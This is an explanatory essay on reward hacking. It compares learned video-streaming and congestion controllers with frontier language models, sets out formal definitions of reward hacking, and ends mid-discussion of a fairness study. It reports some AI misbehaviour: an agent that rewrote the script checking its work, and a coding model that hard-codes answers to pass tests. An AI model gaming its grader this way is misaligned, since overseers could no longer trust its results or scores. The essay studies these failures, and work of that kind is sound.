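# What reward hacking in networking controllers teaches about reward hacking in frontier AI

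## How network controllers and frontier models are trained on a reward

A learned network controller is a small neural network that makes repeated decisions inside a computer network, such as which video quality to download next or how fast to send data. Since about 2017, researchers have trained such controllers by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to increase a number called the reward. Developers now also apply reinforcement learning to frontier models, the most capable large language models of their time, on a much wider range of tasks. Either kind of system can earn a high reward without doing what its designers want, which researchers call reward hacking. Network researchers have measured a related gap between simulator scores and results for real users. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) streamed television to more than 63,000 people and found that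 a learned controller that did well in simulation did not outperform a much simpler hand-written rule.

### Streaming video

Internet video arrives in chunks, each a few seconds long. The streaming service stores every chunk in several versions, from small and blurred to large and sharp, and the player requests one version of each. Downloaded chunks wait in a buffer. Playback drains the buffer at one second of video per second, while new chunks arrive as fast as the connection allows. If the buffer runs empty, the video stalls, meaning the picture freezes until the next chunk has fully arrived. Adaptive bitrate streaming (ABR) is the task of choosing which version of each chunk to request as the connection changes.

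Suppose a viewer has 10 seconds of video in the buffer and a connection of 2 megabits per second. The next chunk lasts 4 seconds, and its sharpest version has a bitrate (the amount of data per second of video) of 4.3 megabits per second. Downloading that version takes 8.6 seconds and leaves 5.4 seconds in the buffer. A second chunk at the same quality also takes 8.6 seconds, but the buffer runs out after 5.4, so the video freezes for 3.2 seconds. If both chunks had a bitrate of 1.85 megabits per second, the buffer would have grown slightly. The choice of quality for the first chunk partly caused the stall, even though it did no visible harm at the time.

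Engineers wrote rules for this problem long before anyone trained a neural network on it. One such rule, buffer-based control, chooses a bitrate from the buffer level alone. In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) tested a version that tries to keep at least 5 seconds in the buffer and requests the highest available bitrate once the buffer holds more than 15 seconds.

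Model predictive control (MPC) forecasts connection speed from the last five downloads. It then calculates how every possible sequence of the next five choices would affect the buffer, and scores each sequence with a quality-of-experience (QoE) formula, which combines picture quality, stalls and changes of quality into one number. With six versions of each chunk, there are 7,776 sequences to compare. The player requests the first chunk of the best sequence, then repeats the calculation for the next request. A cautious variant, RobustMPC, lowers the forecast according to the largest recent forecasting error.

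### Sharing a link

In congestion control, the sender decides how fast to send data. A computer sending a large file shares links with other senders, and it usually has no direct information about how many there are or how much the links can carry. It relies on acknowledgements, the short messages that the receiver returns as packets of data arrive. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast makes packets queue at the slowest link, which delays every packet. Once the queue is full, the link discards the excess. For example, if a link carries 10 megabits per second with a round trip of 40 milliseconds, 50 kilobytes in transit fill it, and any more data only lengthens the queue.

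CUBIC, the default congestion-control rule in Linux, treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and cuts the sending rate. This works badly on mobile connections, where packets also get lost for other reasons, such as a phone switching base stations. With BBR, a newer rule from Google, the sender builds an explicit model of the network path from recent delivery rates, round-trip times and losses (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2024, *BBR Congestion Control*). It uses the model to set how fast it sends and how much data it keeps in transit.

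### Reinforcement learning

Both problems involve a long series of decisions whose consequences arrive late, and reinforcement learning suits such problems. At each step, the system receives an observation and takes an action. The environment changes in response, and the system receives a reward and the next observation. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. In the controllers discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

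Training aims for the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away still counts for more than a third of an immediate one. This forward reach matters a good deal in networking. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, also tried a discount factor of 0, under which only the immediate reward counts, and their controller failed to learn a useful policy.

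The weights change by trial and error. For each observation s the policy gives every action a a probability π(a | s), and during training the system draws its actions at random according to these probabilities. Afterwards the training program estimates the advantage A, which is how much more total reward the chosen action brought than the policy earns on average from the same situation. The weights θ then move by a small step:

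θ ← θ + α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in the weights that most increases the logarithm of the action's probability, and α sets the size of the step. The update therefore makes an action more likely if it turned out better than average and less likely if it turned out worse. The intended objective, meaning what the designers want from the system, affects the update only through the reward they wrote down.

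### Pensieve and Aurora

Pensieve, the streaming controller of Mao and colleagues, chooses a bitrate for each chunk of video. For a video in six versions, its network receives 25 numbers: the speed and duration of each of the last eight downloads, the size of each version of the next chunk, the buffer level, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate. It outputs a probability for each of the six bitrates, which range from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. The reward is the chunk's QoE score. A second network, the critic, is used only during training, where it estimates how much reward is still to come so that the training program can compute the advantage.

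Training on real downloads would have been slow, so Mao and colleagues wrote a simulator. It takes a trace, a recording of how a real connection's speed varied, and calculates how long the chosen chunk would have taken to download. It drains the simulated buffer by that time, records any stall, and adds the new chunk. The simulator lets Pensieve go through 100 hours of video in 10 minutes. The traces came from American broadband lines and from phones on Norwegian buses and trains, and Pensieve trained on roughly 140 hours of them. Sixteen copies of the controller trained in parallel on different traces, and training took about four hours in total. In the designers' own tests, Pensieve's average QoE was 12 to 25 percent above that of the best existing rule, measured with the same formula used as its reward.

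Aurora, the congestion controller of Jay and colleagues, works the same way. It divides time into short intervals and computes three statistics for each: whether delay is rising or falling, the current delay relative to the lowest the connection has seen, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. Jay and colleagues chose ratios and trends over absolute values so that the policy would work across different links. From a short history of these statistics, the policy outputs a single number that raises or lowers the sending rate. An output of 1 raises it by 2.5 percent. The reward increases with the amount of data delivered and decreases with delay and packet loss.

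Aurora's simulator is simpler than Pensieve's and uses no recordings. A few hundred lines of Python simulate one sender on a link with a randomly chosen capacity (1.2 to 6 megabits per second), delay (50 to 500 milliseconds), queue size (2 to 2,981 packets), and rate of random packet loss (up to 5 percent). No other traffic competes for the link during training, although congestion control exists because senders share links. Jay and colleagues suggested that a version trained with competing senders might learn to cause packet loss on purpose, so that senders using older rules would back off.

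### Fugu, which learns only to predict

Yan and colleagues' controller, Fugu, keeps the MPC planner and uses machine learning only for the forecast. A neural network receives the sizes and transmission times of the last eight chunks, some statistics from the sender's congestion control, and the size of a chunk that the planner is considering. It returns a probability for each of 21 ranges of transmission time, from under 0.25 seconds to over 9.75 seconds. The planner uses these probabilities to pick the plan with the highest expected QoE over the next five chunks.

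Fugu and Pensieve differ more in training than their designs might suggest. Fugu's network makes forecasts, and the right answer is known as soon as the chunk arrives. It can therefore learn from records of past viewing through supervised learning, which reduces the error between the network's output and the known answer. Pensieve can't learn as directly from such records, because they show only what followed the choice the player made. It needs an environment that responds to its own choices, which in practice has meant a simulator. Fugu doesn't need a simulator, and Yan and colleagues retrained its network every day on the previous two weeks of viewing data from Puffer, their public television website.

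Fugu does not use the QoE formula to train its network. A badly chosen formula would still make the planner choose badly, but an engineer can read the planner's rule and change it without retraining anything.

### Frontier models

Frontier models go through both types of training, one after the other. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The text supplies the right answer each time and the model's outputs have no consequences, so this phase is more like training Fugu's predictor than training Pensieve. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts the largest model's training text at 33 trillion tokens.

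Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The observation is now the text so far, including the task, and the action is the text the model adds. A grader, the part of the training environment that turns behaviour into a reward, scores the result. The first models trained this way to reach a wide public were scored using human ratings. People compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a short history of the field, traces this method from OpenAI's InstructGPT to ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that training a model to write out long reasoning improves its mathematics and programming. By mid-2026, developers were judging their new flagship models mainly on long tasks that the models carry out as agents using tools.

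DeepSeek's report describes current practice in some detail. The company first trains a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, programming, work as an agent, and following instructions. Each specialist learns from examples and then by a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same problem and training makes the above-average ones more likely. This is the same principle as Pensieve's advantage, except that the baseline comes from the other answers instead of a critic. Fixed rules or test cases grade the answers when a program can check them. For tasks without a simple check, DeepSeek has replaced the usual reward model with the language model being trained, which judges answers against a written rubric. Reinforcement learning improves its judgement along with its answers. Finally, DeepSeek trains a single model to imitate all the specialists.

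Networking has no counterpart to a grader that learns. Pensieve and Aurora get their rewards from fixed formulas of a line or two.

An agent also needs an environment to act in. Moonshot AI's report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning through interaction with real and synthetic environments. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes the parts of such an environment, though one used to test models rather than train them. The model receives a written task, a command shell, a Python interpreter and access to files. It issues a command, receives the output and continues until it finishes or 15 minutes have passed. A grader outside the model's workspace then collects the files the model produced and checks them against results it recomputed on hidden data.

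### Size, tasks and actions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published the sizes of their strongest models, so current figures come from models whose weights anyone can download. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3, describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. About 104 billion of them are active at a time, according to the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026). The papers on the network controllers give layer sizes but not total parameter counts, so those have to be estimated from the layers.

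| | Pensieve | Aurora | Fugu's predictor | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | a few hundred thousand | about 1,500 | about 7,000 in each of five networks | 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) |
| Input | 25 numbers | 3 statistics for each of up to 10 intervals | about 20 numbers | up to a million tokens |
| Output | one of six bitrates | a change of sending rate | a forecast | text, including commands |
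| Training material | about 140 hours of recorded network speeds | random simulated links | two weeks of real viewing | 33 trillion tokens (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), then graded tasks |

Kimi K3 thus has roughly ten million times as many weights as Pensieve. It also handles many more tasks. Pensieve does only one, and Mao and colleagues trained a new network for each version of the QoE formula they wanted to test. A frontier model gets its task from the prompt and uses the same weights to write a proof, a program or a letter.

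The range of actions a system can take probably matters most for reward hacking. Pensieve can affect its score only by choosing among six bitrates, and no sequence of them can alter the program that computes the score. An agent with a command shell can read and change whatever files its permissions allow. In one episode Thaman describes, those files included the script that checked the agent's submission.

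## Which failures count as reward hacking

Researchers readily call it reward hacking when an agent rewrites the script that checks its work and gets a full score for work it never did. A video controller that scores well in a simulator but stalls on real connections has also failed, though the failure has a different cause and needs a different fix. Most failures that network researchers have reported are more like the controller's than the agent's, so how much they reveal about frontier models depends partly on how broadly reward hacking is defined.

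### Informal definitions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early and influential account of reward hacking. The paper counts an objective as open to reward hacking if a system can maximise it in some easy way that the designer would reject. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can collect the full reward by closing its eyes. One cause the paper lists is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that goes along with success under ordinary conditions stops doing so once a system optimises it hard. A robot's use of bleach may track how much it cleans, but if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it can get the same reward by pouring the bleach down the drain.

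Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use that closely related term for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the outcome the designer wanted. For example, a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the red block over. Their "specification" includes the training environment as well as the reward, so exploiting a simulator bug also counts, as when a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, distinguish gaming the training signal from breaking the constraints of the environment, but both count as reward hacking.

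Nobody can identify reward hacking from the behaviour alone. Krakovna and colleagues place the overturned block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the AlphaGo move that startled Go experts and helped win the game. In both cases training produced an unexpected way to earn the reward, and whether it counts as a success or a failure depends only on what the designers wanted.

These definitions do not require the system to understand what it is doing. NIST, the American standards agency, took the same position on evaluations in late 2025. A solution that violates the evaluator's intent can undermine the validity of a measurement whether or not the model understood the violation. A controller with 1,500 weights can therefore hack its reward in the full sense of the term.

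### The formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the idea into mathematics. They compare two reward functions in the same environment. The true reward captures everything the designer wants, and the proxy is the reward that the training program uses. Write J(π) for the return of a policy π, meaning its expected total reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

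J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A pair of proxy and true reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

Suppose a streaming controller has only three policies. Low always requests small versions of the video, Medium matches its requests to the connection speed, and High requests the sharpest versions, which causes some stalls. The proxy is the total bitrate minus a small penalty for stalls, while the true return measures viewer satisfaction. The numbers are invented.

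| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 50 |
| Medium | 60 | 65 |
| High | 70 | 55 |

Going from Low to Medium raises both returns. Going from Medium to High raises the proxy return from 60 to 70 but lowers the true return from 65 to 55, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. A training program that compares policies by the proxy ends at High, although the true return improves at first. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the true reward likewise rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed.

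The designers could make the proxy unhackable for these three policies by increasing the penalty for stalls until High scores 60, the same as Medium. No switch among the three would then raise the proxy return and lower the true one. Skalse and colleagues proved that practically any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that still tells some policies apart and need not rank them exactly as the true reward does.

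The guarantee no longer holds if the controller can randomise. If it tosses a coin at the start of each video and follows Low on heads and Medium on tails, its expected returns are the averages of theirs, 50 on the proxy and 57.5 on the true reward. Switching from the coin toss to High raises the proxy return from 50 to 60 but lowers the true return from 57.5 to 55, so the improved proxy is hackable.

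The general argument works the same way. Mixtures of Low and Medium form a scale from 0 to 100 percent Medium. High scores the same as 100 percent Medium on the proxy, but the same as a mixture with only one third Medium on the true reward. Any mixture between those two points, such as the coin toss, is therefore worse than High on the proxy and better on the true reward. Such reversals disappear only if every policy matches the same mixture on both rewards, in which case the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

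Skalse and colleagues proved the result for the set of all policies that randomise at each step, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return and so cannot guide training. Considering only policies with close to the best possible proxy return does not help, because the theorem holds for them too.

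Almost every practical proxy is therefore hackable, including Pensieve's QoE formula and any ordinary set of unit tests, so the theorem is useful as a warning but poor for sorting failures. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which training is unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

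Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion using an economic model. In it, an agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, and the evaluation measures only some of them. They prove that the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured aspects than would be best for the designer. The proof assumes only that the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation, so the result holds even if the agent does not intend to cheat. However, Wang and Huang call any such shortfall reward hacking, and by that definition practically every trained system reward hacks.

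### Hacking as an event

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition that identifies actual failures. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human behaviour or an existing rule. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. This excludes rewards that were hopeless from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

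In the streaming example, assuming the correlation holds, High counts as reward hacking if Medium is the base policy, because High's 55 is below Medium's 65. If Low is the base policy, High is only a disappointing improvement. The classification therefore depends on which policy the designers would otherwise have used. This test suits networking because an older rule is nearly always available for comparison.

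Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a traffic simulator in which a small number of self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. After training on average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000.

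### A test that separates four failures

Three other failures can look like reward hacking. Distribution shift means that a system faces different conditions in use than it did in training. Rare-condition weakness means that a system does badly in conditions too uncommon to affect its average score much. In an attack on the inputs, somebody feeds the system false information, such as fake measurements of connection speed.

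*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents small test environments built around this difference. Each has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. The paper calls a failure a robustness problem if the two are identical and the agent still does badly, and a specification problem if they differ. In one specification problem, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so it can earn as much by moving back and forth over one tile as by sailing round the course. In one robustness problem, the agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the test version moves the bridge by one cell. An agent that walks into the lava does badly on both the reward and the performance function.

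A failure counts as reward hacking if the training score stays high while the intended result falls, with both measured on the same episodes. A controller's average score in the simulator also stays high under distribution shift, because the simulator never produced the conditions in which the controller fails. The tester should therefore apply the reward formula to the sessions in which viewers had a poor experience.

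"High" must also be relative to something, since every controller scores badly on a terrible connection. The natural choice is a reference policy run under the same conditions. A system hacks its reward if it scores above the reference on the reward and below it on the intended result. The system and the reference then form the reversed pair that Skalse and colleagues describe, and both policies have actually been run.

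| Failure | Reward in the failing episodes | Source of the failing conditions | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | high | none needed beyond training itself | a better reward, grader or environment |
| Distribution shift | low | ordinary use that differs from training | more representative training data |
| Rare-condition weakness | low | uncommon cases | finding such cases and training on them |
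| Attack on the inputs | low | an adversary | protecting or checking the inputs |

An attacker who falsified the reward signal would produce a high score and a bad result without any fault in the policy, so applying the test also requires knowing who falsified the signal. If the system did it, the failure is reward tampering, which Skalse and colleagues treat as a special case of reward hacking. Leike and colleagues give a simple example in which an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and can make all of them look watered by putting a bucket over its head.

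### Five hard cases

**A streaming controller that maximises bitrate.** The version of Pensieve that ran on Puffer had a reward of bitrate minus penalties for stalls and bitrate changes. But viewers see picture quality, and its relation to bitrate varies from chunk to chunk. Yan and colleagues found that Pensieve delivered less picture quality per byte than controllers that plan for average picture quality. The test is positive wherever extra bits raise the reward without improving the picture. The hacking is mild, because more bits usually do improve the picture. The case is also mixed, because Pensieve's training recordings may not have represented the networks on Puffer. Pensieve's picture quality was lower than that of buffer-based control, with no detectable difference in stalls. This result would satisfy Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if Pensieve also scored higher than buffer-based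 control on Pensieve's own bitrate-based reward.

Yan and colleagues also trained a version of Fugu's predictor in an emulator, which runs real software over an imitation network. On the real Internet, this version did far worse than every other controller in the comparison. The failure is distribution shift rather than reward hacking, because poor pictures and long stalls both lower the QoE score that Fugu's planner maximises, so the score would have fallen along with actual performance.

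**A congestion controller that collapses on one odd link.** Suppose a controller does well on thousands of links but almost stops sending on one unusual kind. If that kind appears once in 10,000 training episodes, earning no reward on it lowers the controller's average score by only about 0.01 percent, so training hardly corrects the fault. This is rare-condition weakness rather than reward hacking, because little data arrives on that link and the reward there is very low. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) describes a system that searches for such links. It runs a learned controller and several standard ones, including BBR and CUBIC, under the same changing conditions and measures the learned controller's regret, meaning how far it falls behind the best of them.

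The congestion controller Aurora is rewarded only for its own sender's results. If a controller with such a reward takes most of a shared link, its score can stay high while everyone else's connection becomes very slow. Sharing the link is part of what congestion control is for, so this failure counts as reward hacking, even though competing traffic would also be a distribution shift for Aurora.

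Amodei and colleagues would probably file this case under negative side effects, which they list separately from reward hacking. Their example is a robot that knocks over a vase because the direct path is quicker. They trace both problems to a wrong objective, and Leike and colleagues class both as specification problems. The two differ in whether the harm is incidental or produces the reward. A controller that sends fast and happens to leave others less bandwidth resembles the robot with the vase. Jay and colleagues worried about a controller that causes packet loss on purpose to make others slow down. That controller would earn its reward through the harm, like the cars blocking the on-ramps, so it would be reward hacking in the narrow sense too.

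**A coding model that special-cases its tests.** Suppose the grader checks a sorting program on three lists, and the model writes a program that recognises those lists and returns stored answers. The program passes every test but can't sort any other list. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes hard-coded answers like these as one of the ways AI agents often cheat. This is the clearest example of reward hacking among the five cases, because the grader scored the model's act of writing the program and gave full marks to a useless one. That holds even if one calls the program's failure on a fourth list distribution shift.

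### Is the comparison built on a loose use of the term?

Network researchers usually discuss their controllers' failures as problems of generalisation, meaning how well a system copes with conditions outside its training, and seldom as reward hacking. Mao and colleagues reported that Pensieve generalises well, even to networks it had not trained on. Yan and colleagues answered that algorithms trained in emulators may not generalise to the Internet. They suspected that the recordings used to develop such algorithms had missed much of the Internet's variability, including its rare extremes.

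A critic can therefore object that the comparison with frontier models works only if "reward hacking" covers anything that goes wrong after training. Writers on AI safety sometimes stretch the term that far. Rogero applies it to a model that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays by recognising scans from hospitals with more pneumonia, and that did much worse on unfamiliar scans. By the test above, this is distribution shift rather than reward hacking, because the model's accuracy, which it was trained to maximise, fell along with its usefulness.

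The objection matters in practice because a fix for one failure can be useless for another. Fugu benefited from training on data from real viewers, but the same change would not fix a controller whose reward counts bits. That controller would learn to collect bits on real connections instead of simulated ones. Better training algorithms can even make reward hacking worse because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would have missed.

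One can reply that the methods for detecting a gap between score and result work whatever the cause. A field trial that randomly assigns viewers to controllers measures what the viewers got, so it will expose a bad controller whether the reward or the simulator was at fault. Developers often learn that a result is bad before they know why.

The categories also overlap more than the table shows, because a system that optimises a proxy can cause its own distribution shift. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that such optimisation drives a system into situations that the base policy hardly ever reaches, where the correlation between proxy and true reward breaks down. For example, human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on an on-ramp. When the researchers added a penalty for straying from the situations and actions typical of the base policy, the true reward in the traffic simulator was about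 −1,150, roughly twice as good as the base policy's.

A check can detect reward hacking only if it measures something other than the reward. Yan and colleagues measured picture quality directly when they tested Pensieve on real connections, so they could discover that bitrate was a poor stand-in for it. If they had judged Pensieve by its own bitrate formula, they could have discovered a distribution shift but not this flaw in the reward. Similarly, an automated search for conditions in which a controller's reward falls behind that of a reference will miss reward hacking, because the reward is high when hacking occurs. For a coding model, the independent measure might come from hidden tests or from a person who reads the program.

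The reply does not cover what causes reward hacking, how often it happens or how to fix it. A predictor that fails outside its emulator and a controller that performs very badly on an unusual link are not evidence that frontier models will exploit their graders. Those two cases are useful mainly for the methods that exposed them. The cases of the bitrate reward and the crowded link are more relevant to frontier models because their rewards left out something the designers wanted.

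## The reward that is measured and the result that is wanted

The Pensieve and Aurora controllers are convenient cases for studying how a reward differs from the result its designers want, because anyone can read their reward formulas and see what they include and omit.

### Pensieve's formula

Mao and colleagues scored a video of N chunks as

QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, and q converts it into a quality score. Tₙ is the number of seconds the video stalls while chunk n downloads, and μ is the penalty per second of stalling. The last sum subtracts every change in quality from one chunk to the next. Mao and colleagues used three versions of the formula.

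| Version | Quality score q(R) | Stall penalty μ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | the bitrate in megabits per second, from 0.3 to 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Logarithmic | the logarithm of the bitrate divided by the lowest bitrate | 2.66 |
| High definition | 1, 2, 3, 12, 15 and 20 for the six bitrates | 8 |

In the first two versions, the penalty for a one-second stall equals the reward for one chunk at the highest bitrate. In the high-definition version, the penalty is less than half the reward for such a chunk. Viewers differ considerably in how they weigh sharpness against stalls, so no single value of μ is right for everybody.

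The weight can determine which chunk the controller picks. Suppose a connection carries 2 megabits per second, the buffer holds 5 seconds of video, and the last chunk had a bitrate of 2.85 megabits per second. Another 4-second chunk at 2.85 takes 5.7 seconds to download, so the video stalls for 0.7 seconds. A chunk at 1.85 takes 3.7 seconds and causes no stall, but the formula subtracts 1 for the drop in quality. The linear version scores the two choices as follows.

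| | Drop to 1.85 | Stay at 2.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.85 | 2.85 |
| Penalty for changing quality | 1.00 | 0 |
| Stall | none | 0.7 seconds |
| Score if μ = 4.3 | 0.85 | −0.16 |
| Score if μ = 1 | 0.85 | 2.15 |

With the published weight of 4.3, the controller earns more by dropping to the lower bitrate. With a weight of 1, it earns more by letting the video freeze. In both cases, the other four bitrates score worse than the better of these two options. For this chunk alone, the better choice changes at a weight of about 2.9. If later chunks count too, it changes at about 1.4, because the connection can't sustain a bitrate of 2.85 and the controller will eventually incur the penalty for dropping anyway.

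Researchers have chosen very different weights. In Pensieve's linear formula, an extra megabit per second on one chunk offsets 0.23 seconds of stalling. Yan and colleagues measured picture quality in decibels and set μ to 100 for Fugu, so an extra decibel on one chunk offsets only a hundredth of a second of stalling. At Facebook, Mao, Chen and colleagues used an automated search to shape the reward (*Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

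A controller can score well on its formula and still behave in ways that few viewers would ask for. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, a controller trained on the high-definition version of its formula first requested chunks at the lowest bitrate, 300 kilobits per second, to fill the buffer quickly. It then jumped to 1,850, the lowest bitrate that counts as high definition, and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. RobustMPC, the rule that plans five chunks ahead, did not do this and mostly requested bitrates in between. Mao and colleagues present the example as a success of long-term planning, which it is for a viewer who strongly prefers high definition, but a viewer who dislikes a blurred opening might disagree.

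*Tiyuntsong* (2018), a paper on another learned streaming controller, uses Pensieve to argue that a high QoE score does not guarantee a good streaming policy. It argues against adding several goals together with fixed weights, because a controller can then get a good total score while giving viewers an unexpected and unstable picture.

### Bits and picture quality

Puffer stores each chunk in ten versions, whose average bitrates range from about 200 to about 5,500 kilobits per second. Pensieve's reward on Puffer used only these averages as its proxy for picture quality. When a newsreader sits still at a desk, a middle version may already look nearly perfect, and requesting a higher-bitrate version raises the reward without improving the picture much. In a football match, the same step may improve the picture much more, but the reward rises by the same amount.

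Yan and colleagues measured picture quality by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares each compressed chunk with the original video. They report SSIM in decibels, where higher is better. The five controllers in their randomized trial performed as follows.

| Controller | What it maximises for the picture | Average SSIM | Time stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | SSIM | 16.64 dB | 0.13% |
| MPC | SSIM | 16.61 dB | 0.22% |
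| Buffer-based control | SSIM of each chunk, within a size limit | 16.56 dB | 0.19% |
| Pensieve | bitrate | 16.26 dB | 0.17% |
| RobustMPC | SSIM | 16.01 dB | 0.12% |

Pensieve had the second-highest average bitrate of the five, behind buffer-based control, but the second-lowest picture quality. Its picture quality was 0.30 decibels lower than buffer-based control's, a modest loss that corresponds to roughly 7 percent more measured distortion.

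The trial does not show how much of the loss came from the reward, because Pensieve differed from the other four controllers in its inputs as well as in what it maximised. Yan and colleagues point out that the others received the SSIM of every available version of the upcoming chunks, while Pensieve did not. They could not modify Pensieve to maximise SSIM, and they say that a version with this information might do better.

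Unrepresentative training recordings explain only part of Pensieve's poor performance. Yan and colleagues later trained a version of Pensieve on network speeds recorded from real Puffer sessions, with the same kind of reward. It did better than the original but still significantly worse than buffer-based control and Fugu. The bitrate reward may be one cause, as may the missing SSIM data and other weaknesses of training in a simulator. Training two copies of Pensieve with the same inputs and recordings, one rewarded for bitrate and the other for SSIM, would be a cleaner test of the reward's effect.

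RobustMPC shows that a better measure is not enough by itself. It was designed to maximise SSIM but still had the worst picture quality, probably because its cautious speed forecasts led it to request small chunks. It also had the fewest stalls.

Bitrate is convenient because the streaming service already knows it. Calculating SSIM for every version added about 40 percent to the computation needed to encode the video. SSIM is also a proxy, since it may not match how viewers judge picture quality.

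*Optimizing Adaptive Video Streaming with Human Feedback* (Huang and Wu, 2023) presents Jade, a controller whose reward is learned from viewers' ratings. People use rating scales differently, so one viewer's 4 out of 5 may mean the same as another's 3. Huang and Wu therefore trained the reward model on how each viewer ranked the videos rather than on average scores. They report QoE improvements of 8 to 38 percent, depending on network conditions. Fixed reward formulas are common in networking but not universal, and Jade resembles a language model trained on human ratings more closely than Pensieve does.

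### Aurora's formula and other people's traffic

Jay and colleagues rewarded Aurora in each interval with

10 × throughput − 1000 × delay − 2000 × loss

Throughput is measured in packets per second, delay in seconds, and loss as the fraction of sent packets that the receiver did not acknowledge. One more packet per second therefore offsets 10 milliseconds of added delay, or half a percentage point of added loss.

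Other senders do not appear in the formula. Suppose two senders share a link that carries 500 packets per second, about 6 megabits per second. If they split it equally, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and no loss, each earns 2,500 − 100 = 2,400. Now suppose one of them pushes its share up to 450 packets per second, and in doing so raises the delay to 0.2 seconds and its own loss to 5 percent. It earns 4,500 − 200 − 100 = 4,200. The other sender is left with 50 packets per second, which has no effect on the first sender's reward. The added delay and loss cost the first sender only as much as 20 packets per second bring in. (The numbers are invented, but the weights are Aurora's.)

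Jay and colleagues knew about this gap and named fairness as an open challenge. Adding a fairness term to the reward would not have closed it on its own, because Aurora trained with only one sender on each link, and measuring fairness requires at least two.

Designers can sometimes catch an omission before training. In *MARLIN*, Galliera, Morelli and colleagues (2023) first based a congestion controller's reward only on how much data the receiver had acknowledged. They saw that this would encourage the controller to fill queues, since the reward did not penalize delay. In a second version, they reduced the credit for acknowledged data whenever the round-trip time rose above its recent minimum. They deliberately left fairness for later research.

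A research group at the University of Sussex has since tested the learned congestion controllers whose code was public and found unfairness in almost every network setup. The group traced this to rewards that did not include fairness. Aurora's senders took all the bandwidth they could find and left little for other traffic, including other Aurora senders.

Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) reported a larger follow-up in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, running 6,270 data flows over 404 hours on an emulated network. They tested three controllers trained by reinforcement learning (Orca, Sage and Astraea) and an online learning method (Vivace) against two hand-designed rules (CUBIC and BBR version 3). In the basic fairness test, one sender starts alone on a 100 megabit per second link, and a second joins after a quarter of the first one's running time. They compared the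 two senders' throughput over the last 500 round trips, after both had had time to settle. They repeated the test with different round-trip times and with short, medium and long queues, and ran each setup five times.

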